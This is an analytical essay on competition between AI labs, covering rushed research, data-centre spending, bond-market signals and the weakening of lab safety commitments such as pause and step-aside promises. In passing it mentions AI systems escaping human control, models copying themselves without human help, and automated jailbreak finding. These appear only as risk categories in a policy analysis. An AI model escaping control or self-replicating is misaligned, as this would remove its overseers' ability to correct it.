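Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the next. Their careers depend partly on winning. They upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records dates and an accuracy score for each structure. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to test whether competition makes scientists rush.

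Two teams counted as racing if they worked on the same or a very similar protein and the slower team uploaded its structure to the archive before the faster team's was released. By this definition, about 8% of the structures from ordinary university and company labs had been in a race, though this misses races in which a team gave up early.

They measured speed as the time between a team's X-ray experiment and its upload. This leaves out the time spent growing the protein crystal, which can take longest, so they are more cautious about this measure. They measured quality by combining scores for how detailed the X-ray data were, how well the finished structure fitted data the team had set aside for checking, and how many of its chemical bonds were at implausible angles.

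Scientists compete hardest over important proteins, so Hill and Stein needed a measure of importance that didn't depend on how the work turned out. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein's structure from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

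The important proteins were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years. The quality of their work was also about 0.7 standard deviations lower, which, if quality scores follow a bell curve, is a drop from the middle of the ranking to about the 24th percentile.

### Was it really the rush?

Hill and Stein checked whether quality was lower because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the structure, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the drop in quality by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists are drawn to fashionable proteins. Quality was still about half a standard deviation lower on the important ones, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

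The most persuasive comparison is with publicly funded groups that try to solve the structures of as many different kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs. They spent slightly longer on important proteins, while other labs spent less time on them, and the quality of their work fell less as importance rose. If quality fell only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should have fallen by about the same amount in both kinds of lab.

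Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is especially relevant to AI developers because it isolates the effect of believing that a rival is close. A survey can't show what the researchers would do in their own labs, but the results match the pattern in the archive.

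Later teams uploaded new structures of the same proteins and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such improvements since 1971, and argue that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down.

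AI developers can often fix a rushed product in the same way, though not after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to fix it.

### How the models hold up

The evidence supports the basic prediction, that people take less care when a rival is close, fairly well. The protein study is the best support because it compares real scientists who faced more competition with others who faced less. The companies in Intelligence Rising behaved as the models predict, though this may be weak evidence. The experiment with volunteers is consistent with the prediction but can't test it, since no volunteer raced alone.

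The protein study also supports the prediction that bigger prizes make races more dangerous. More teams pursued the important proteins, and their work on those proteins was worse. But losing these races was far from ruinous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Hill and Stein wrote that these contests are not winner-take-all.

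In Armstrong's model, with such a small penalty for losing, a team with a modest lead could be completely safe. Scientists rushed anyway, perhaps because they work in secret and rarely know whether they have a lead. If AI developers are similar, sharing the winner's profits with the losers might not slow them down much unless they also knew how far ahead they were.

The models are least accurate about how people respond to danger. In the long-run simulations by Han, Pereira and colleagues, developers choose safety without being told to when the risk is high enough. But raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference to how volunteers behaved. Real developers have much more time to think than the volunteers did, but they know the risks much less precisely.

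Copying could help as well as harm, because if a rival's Unsafe move makes a player more likely to choose Unsafe next, a rival's Safe move makes that less likely. Fudenberg and Koh's argument that two firms can stop without a treaty depends on each firm responding to the other in a similar way and quickly seeing what the other has done. The volunteers saw every move immediately, but players of Intelligence Rising could cheat in secret, and their agreements usually failed.

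There is very little evidence on whether people become less careful as the finish approaches, the question that matters most for developers who think transformative AI is near. The only direct support comes from Intelligence Rising, where companies neglected safety until the last turns. Hill and Stein didn't measure how close scientists thought they were to finishing. In the experiment, every round from the fifth onwards was equally likely to be the last, so participants couldn't tell when they were near the end. A better test would tell some pairs they had ten rounds left and others a thousand, with the same prize and risk.

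## How do investors and data-centre builders act on the belief?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 on capital projects, mostly data centres and the chips inside them, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent $410 billion in 2025, by a *Wall Street Journal* tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). This spending could come from a belief that transformative AI is close, but it could also come from customers wanting more computing than the companies can supply.

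### The argument from unequal regret

Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and Google, told analysts in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". If Google built too much, he said, its other businesses could use the equipment. Mark Zuckerberg went further in September 2025. He said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that building too slowly was the greater risk, because superintelligence might come soon, before Meta was ready.

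Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend an extra $100 billion on data centres. With probability *p*, AI turns out to be hugely valuable and the spending earns a profit *V* of $900 billion. Otherwise the company reuses or sells some of the equipment and takes a loss *L* of $60 billion. Spending is the better bet if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which here means any *p* above about 6%. At 10%, the company expects to gain 0.1 × 900 − 0.9 × 60 = $36 billion, even though the bet fails nine times out of ten.

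Pichai and Zuckerberg compare the sizes of the two mistakes, *V* and *L*, but say little about *p*. This is a serious omission because if *p* were 1%, a company that spent the money should expect to lose about $50 billion, even though missing out would still cost fifteen times as much as overspending.

Rivals weaken the argument too. If four companies make the same bet and only one can win the $900 billion, each has a one-in-four chance of the prize even if AI succeeds. At *p* = 10%, the expected gain of $36 billion becomes an expected loss of $36 billion, and the bet has a positive expected return only if *p* is above 25%. The argument also sets no limit on spending, because an executive can repeat it for each further $100 billion, although each is likely to add less to the chance of winning.

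Pichai and Zuckerberg rely on different parts of the formula. Pichai says Google can reuse the equipment, which would make *L* small, so his argument can work even if AI is only moderately successful. Zuckerberg needs a large *V* because Meta doesn't rent out computing as Google does and so has fewer uses for spare capacity. In April 2026 he told analysts that Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026).

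Both versions count only the company's money, so *L* leaves out any harm to people who aren't shareholders.

### How much they have committed

The four companies mostly raised their spending plans during 2026:

| | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
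| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion lower than its July figure only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows down.

This spending is using up most of their spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to about $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times what it will spend on capital projects this year.

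OpenAI's spending plans are large compared with its revenue. In November 2025 Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and expected annualised revenue to be a little over $20 billion by the end of 2025. In February 2026 CNBC reported a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. The two spending figures cover different periods, and the plans may have changed again since.

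Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted the company to become the leading platform for artificial superintelligence within ten years. In October 2025, SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. It owned about 11% of OpenAI by the end of that year.

### Which bets need transformative AI?

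Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment. It generally expects this equipment to last six years, so a server installed in 2026 will be near the end of its expected life in 2032. Someone who expects AGI in 2050, like the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, would buy that server only if revenue from ordinary customers could cover its cost.

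Data-centre builders might well be able to earn enough to cover their spending. If Google's buildings last 20 years on average, a year's spending of $200 billion adds very roughly $25 billion to its annual costs, so six such years would bring the annual cost to about $150 billion. Google Cloud, which rents out computing, had sales of $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its third-quarter sales were more than double those of a year before. It would have to keep growing quickly for several years, but the economy wouldn't have to change as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

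The same is true of Amazon and Microsoft. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, justified his plans by predicting that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' results and found none at Amazon or Google. That is weak evidence about what the executives believe, since they may think shareholders would rather hear about customers.

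But some of this ordinary demand comes from the AI labs. Anthropic has committed about $110 billion to Amazon and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion to Google, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. If a lab's growth disappoints and it can't pay, the cloud companies lose sales they were counting on. If that lab were Anthropic, Google and Amazon would also lose money on their shares in it and revenue from reselling its models.

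Meta's bet is harder to classify. City AM's *Big Tech results* notes that Meta earns no cloud revenue from its AI spending, and that its shares fell in April when it raised its spending forecast. But AI improves Meta's advertising, and the company's revenue grew 33% that quarter. The advertising gains would justify some of the spending even if "personal superintelligence" never arrived, though it is hard to say how much.

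Anthropic needs very rapid growth to cover its computing commitments, but it doesn't obviously need transformative AI. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports at least $417 billion of binding commitments since late 2025, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Sales have grown so fast that this comparison overstates the burden. Analysts expect revenue of $130 billion in 2027, and at that rate the commitments equal a little over three years of sales. Selling AI for software and office work could conceivably bring in that much. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI could pay off in the same way, whatever Son expects from superintelligence.

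### A fund built on the belief

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should hurry, started an investment fund of the same name in late 2024. His partner was Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*. They began with about $225 million, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). Their thesis was that AI would need enormous quantities of chips, electricity and data centres.

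The fund gained 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. At its peak it managed about $45 billion, including loans and private investments. It had put roughly four dollars into shares for every dollar of its own capital, so a 25% fall in those shares would have wiped it out. Shares in AI hardware companies fell sharply in July, and the fund lost 67% that month. Its banks demanded more collateral, and on 30 July it sold most of its publicly traded shares to a larger fund, Citadel. Those shares rose by 20% or more the same day.

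According to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026), the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. Someone who invested at the start of 2025 had about five and a half times their money, while someone who joined at the end of June 2026 had lost 65%. In his November letter to investors, Aschenbrenner blamed the borrowing, not his view of AI, and wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong.

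His experience shows another weakness in the argument from unequal regret. A company that loses $60 billion and survives can make the bet again, but an investor whose lenders force a sale gains nothing if the shares recover the next day. Investors who borrow have to be right about the date as well as the outcome, and few people who expect transformative AI claim to know the date to within a month.

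The fund had paid off its loans by November, and Aschenbrenner remained just as optimistic. He called Anthropic "shockingly cheap" and projected that its annualised revenue might reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under more restrictive assumptions. The $1.2 trillion projection comes closer to requiring transformative AI than any other bet described here. The fund's earlier profits didn't depend on it, because makers of memory chips are paid when a data centre is built, whether or not it ever runs transformative AI.

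### Why slowing down gets more expensive

Anthropic has signed computing contracts that run for years, and many of the payments fall due however much of the capacity it uses. If it slows down, it can't cut its costs as easily as a lab that rents computers by the day. Its customers, however, mostly pay by usage. In the prospectus for its November share sale, Anthropic warned that this mismatch could strain its finances and raise the risk of default if growth disappointed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

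Suppose a hypothetical lab has revenue of $20 billion a month, pays $12 billion in computer rent and spends $6 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $2 billion. If holding back a model costs it 15% of its revenue, it loses $3 billion in sales and, because its contract fixes the rent, makes a loss of $1 billion. If the rent could also fall by 15%, the lab would still make a profit of $0.8 billion.

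Anthropic's real contracts are on a similar scale. It expects to pay SpaceX, the parent of Musk's xAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $9.3 billion a quarter to one supplier, compared with total revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and, judging by the growth rate Yeni Şafak gives, close to $17 billion in the third.

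The cost of a delay depends on which part of its work a lab slows. Six weeks of payments to SpaceX come to about $4.3 billion, but delaying training needn't waste that money, because the lab can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or run safety experiments. Delaying a release is probably more expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last reported quarter came from models less than six months old, and prices for older models fall quickly. A lab with long contracts therefore loses most from the kind of delay that keeps a risky model away from the public.

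Borrowing means more people would lose from a slowdown. Meta has a 20% share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings, with payments starting in 2028 and 2029. Its partners have invested on the assumption that Meta will still want the buildings. Lenders and landlords could oppose a pause in building transformative AI even if they have no beliefs about it.

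### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October. Companies can be punished for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it is better evidence of what a company believes than an essay. But companies also list every risk their lawyers can think of, to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is therefore sincere, but it doesn't show how likely Anthropic's executives think such a catastrophe is.

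The filing said Anthropic had "recently" put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, according to Tech Trenches. It warned that Anthropic's models might improve more slowly than those of competitors that take fewer precautions. It also said Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and might have given up revenue by doing so, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

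Shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to hurry. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally turn down profitable deals on safety grounds. Its co-founders planned to keep most of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Investors had been told all this, and by the fourth day of the sales campaign they had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer.

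The prospectus also acknowledged that safety work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that it gave no figure for safety spending. Earlier in October, Anthropic had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety.

Reports of the sum raised differ because they date from different stages of the sale. Before the listing, the *Wall Street Journal* expected as much as $100 billion. The final plan was to sell 825 million shares at up to $78 each, for up to $64 billion. Anthropic then set the price at $83, which would have raised $68 billion from the same number of shares. An Associated Press report on WSOC-TV puts the proceeds at $81 billion, or about 976 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic or its banks presumably added shares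 to meet demand.

Anthropic can be cautious more easily if it raises money by selling shares than if it borrows, because it never has to repay shareholders. $81 billion would cover the full SpaceX bill for more than two years. It would also pay for a lot of extra training.

### The 15.9% rise

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining. The shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. That added about $260 billion to the company's value, counting all the shares it might eventually issue. Investors may have liked the caution, but they had several other reasons to buy.

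MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the shares were up only about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the gain came later, closer to when index funds needed to buy.

The stock was also already recovering from a steep fall. It touched $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $91.88 two days later, a rise of 24% with no announcement about pretraining. Between those dates, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Aschenbrenner's enthusiastic letter. Careful investors already knew of a delay because the prospectus had disclosed one a month earlier. In his essay, Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait before using new models to build their successors, and investors may have thought such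 a law would hold back Anthropic's rivals.

One day's price change isn't enough to separate these causes. At most, the rise suggests that investors didn't consider six weeks very costly. Earlier in the autumn, they seemed more worried about a slowdown. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) lists Amodei's and Altman's September comments among the reasons AI shares came under pressure, along with heavy debts and fears that Democratic election victories would make data centres harder to build.

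### Why OpenAI waited

Altman said that listing OpenAI in 2026 would be "ill-advised". Yeni Şafak reports, in its own words rather than Altman's, that the company plans to wait until 2027 to see how the market receives Anthropic, which is an ordinary commercial reason. Staying private spares OpenAI from a daily share price while it decides whether to restart paused work, but its private backers also want a return, and its computing bills don't depend on whether it is listed.

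### Do bond markets expect it?

Share prices are a poor test of whether investors expect transformative AI, because rapid growth should help them and a chance of extinction should hurt them. Interest rates look more promising. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In both cases fewer people lend, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise. In a standard model it equals

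*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is economic growth, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *γ* measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, as in Jones's model. With 1% impatience, 2% growth, no extinction risk and *γ* = 1, the rate is 3%. If growth jumps to 30%, the level that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, the rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 10% chance of extinction each year, it is 13%.

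Few investors would be certain of either outcome. The next table uses the same formula to show what long-term real rates should be today if investors see some chance that growth will jump to 30% in three years, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2%.

| Chance of 30% growth | 10-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 17.8% | 10.7% |

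A 10% chance of a future where everybody is rich lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, because the bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to its owner in that future. Spread over 30 years, that discount adds only about a third of a percentage point to the bond's annual yield.

On 23 November 2026 the real yield on American government bonds was 2.78% for ten years and 3.19% for thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). These yields would be hard to explain if bond investors shared Amodei's views. The yields don't reveal whether investors put the chance of transformative AI soon at zero or at 10%, because nobody knows exactly what rates would be without AI. The ten-year yield had risen by about a percentage point in a year, but investors also expected the American central bank to raise interest rates in December, which is a simpler explanation. In the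 Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin adds that companies borrowing to build data centres are probably pushing rates up already, which would happen even if the data centres only ever ran chatbots.

In the post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong. Markets could stay wrong for some time, because a trader sure that rates would soar could bet against long-term bonds but might run out of money while waiting, much as Aschenbrenner nearly did with shares.

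### How yields move when a model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) takes a different approach, testing whether bond yields change when investors learn something about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

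They sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. If the forecast date for general AI moved closer around a release, they counted that release as good news about the pace of progress. Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases. The pattern held when they dropped up to three releases at a time and when they accounted for economic surprises and other news.

So bond investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues predict. Taken at face value in a simple model, the reaction implies that the average release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to faster AI progress.

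Howard Kung and James Paron, who co-wrote *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest another explanation, which is that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer and more attractive. Björkegren's follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the yields alone can't show that.

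Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models that show the importance of who gets the gains from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI takes over people's jobs, and each household then controls a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households that expect this compete to build up wealth beforehand. Capital offers its usual return plus a claim on future AI labour, so lenders demand much higher interest. In the model, one-year rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

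His 2026 paper reaches the opposite conclusion. If the people who hold safe bonds expect to lose their wages to AI while shareholders collect the profits, they will save more, and rates will fall. In the model, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate drops almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If that model is right, low bond yields don't show that investors doubt transformative AI, because they could equally come from savers who expect it and think somebody else will own it.

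## Which safety commitments change when a rival is close?

A lab's computing contracts oblige it to keep paying for years, even if it slows down. A safety framework can give it a reason to slow down. The framework is a published policy that states which safeguards a developer will have ready when its models reach particular dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish these frameworks.

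### How a framework should bind a developer

The basic unit of a safety policy is an if-then commitment. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must have filters that block such help and enough security to stop a thief from copying the model.

A company can more easily agree to require safeguards for a launch before the capability exists, because nobody there knows yet which product the rule will delay or how close a rival will be. Once a finished model is waiting, every week of delay costs money, and executives have a reason to find the rule excessive. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy "an internal forcing function", meaning staff would have to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and that reaching a threshold would give it evidence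 to persuade governments to act.

A company can rewrite its own safety commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so changing a commitment draws some public criticism and may lead some staff to leave.

A lab loses more by keeping a promise to wait when a rival is close. A lab that is six months ahead can wait a month and still be first, but a lab that is two weeks ahead would lose its lead. If rewriting the promise does a lab about the same harm whatever the size of its lead, the lab is most likely to rewrite it when a rival is close.

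### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

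Under the promise, OpenAI judges whether the other project is safe enough and close enough. The promise also works badly in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI can reply that the rival won't build it first. Since August, Altman has been predicting AGI at OpenAI by the end of the year, and anyone who believes that forecast will never see a reason for OpenAI to step aside.

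In February 2023, OpenAI still cited its 2018 clause about stepping aside to help a rival, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The new principles it published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn, which called this a 180-degree shift and thought the new text put staying competitive first. OpenAI acknowledged in the principles that it had become "a much larger force in the world". That may explain why helping a rival seems less natural to it than in 2018, but a large lab that stopped competing would ease the competitive pressure more than a small one.

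Critics see the omission as a change of purpose. In *Their principles*, caput counts twelve mentions of AGI in the charter and two in its replacement, and thinks OpenAI now gives less priority to the goal that justified its unusual structure. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* finds more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI and who receives them. OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the promise, though, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026.

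### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress was faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures.

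The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened some details. Anthropic would now do its full assessments every six months instead of every three. If a model could survive and copy itself without human help, that would now lead to more evaluation instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that abilities at the original threshold didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards.

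Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not yet defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was approaching ASL-4. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped the commitment to define the next level's evaluations on 31 March 2025, less than two months before they would have been due.

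On 14 May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that only a few employees could steal one. The argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

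Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models approached them without clearly crossing them, so a crossing was weak evidence with which to persuade anyone else.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness.
- One company couldn't meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest security standard, which is supposed to stop the most capable intelligence services, as "currently not possible".

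A worry about rivals was behind all three. Anthropic wrote that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred keeping the company's responses flexible to binding it in advance.

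thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and that some now think safety promises from labs are worth nothing. If Anthropic can't make such a commitment, the newsletter asks, why should anyone else? GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* began with a rather negative view of the update as well, but stressed that Anthropic wasn't lowering any safeguard it already had.

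In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't meet its own requirements, so the argument that they are impossible to meet doesn't support removing the pause. Ambiguous thresholds are a better reason to write clearer ones than to remove the pause. Only the argument about rivals explains why Anthropic would want to continue without the safeguards, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

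### Where the promise to wait survives

Anthropic kept some of its promises to delay, but an appendix to the policy makes them depend on what competitors do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
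| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and careless | Nothing specific |

In the last case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It made this explicit in an April 2026 revision that it described as mostly a clarification.

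The first row resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic has written a similar rule into its policy, without saying how many months make a lead "significant". If the leading American labs are a few months apart, as Amodei says, Anthropic could plausibly decide that the first row doesn't apply. Whether the second row applies depends on the least careful competitor. The models predict the most danger when a competitor is close and careless, which is also when Anthropic promises least.

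Anthropic's defenders can say that an unconditional promise to pause would have been less honest. A company misleads people if it promises to pause but knows it won't while a careless rival is catching up. The conditional promise also gives competitors a reason to improve, because Anthropic has promised to match them if they all do.

### OpenAI's permission to adjust

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model with *High* capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model with *Critical* capability could open entirely new routes to severe harm, and must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

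OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added a clause about rivals. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

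Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and asked for comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risks. The main worry is that developers will keep lowering their safety standards to match each other. The fourth condition limits this, because two developers who each promise to be more protective than the other can't keep undercutting each other. But a careless third developer can still lower the standard for both.

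The third condition is stricter for some dangers than for others. A criminal who can already get help with a weapon from one unguarded model gains little from a second, so OpenAI could often argue that weakening its own safeguards added almost nothing to the overall risk. But dangers from the AI itself add up. If a rival's system has a 2% chance of escaping human control and OpenAI's has an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is 3.96%, almost twice the risk from the rival's system alone. OpenAI therefore couldn't honestly use the rival's recklessness to excuse its own.

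OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause so far. The clause fits poorly with Altman's September 2026 statement, reported by the Free Press Journal, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though it might have seemed a sensible precaution in April 2025. The two are compatible only if OpenAI believes that no adjustment it made under the clause would be reckless. In 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

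The same update removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI now handles it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. Under the new criteria, the framework covers only risks that are, among other things, severe and either instantaneous or impossible to repair. OpenAI's explanation did not mention rivals, and a framework can shrink for reasons other than competition.

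Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also warned that whether the company adopted its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reported a year later that Hassabis, like Amodei, had suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. All three labs have reserved some right to do less if others do less. In return, Anthropic has promised to wait if its competitors are careful, and OpenAI has promised to say so publicly if it lowers its standards.

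### Months of testing, then days

A developer can keep every safeguard and still spend less time checking them. In spring 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The Decoder described the reviews as significantly shorter than they had been since GPT-4, released in 2023.

OpenAI said its tests had to keep up because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. By its account, it made testing faster without making it worse by building a growing set of automated evaluations and continuing to have experts carry out "deep dives".

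There is some evidence that automation can do this. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system reached the goal on 6 October, when the company compared its results with those of bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the test covered only its filters against biological weapons.

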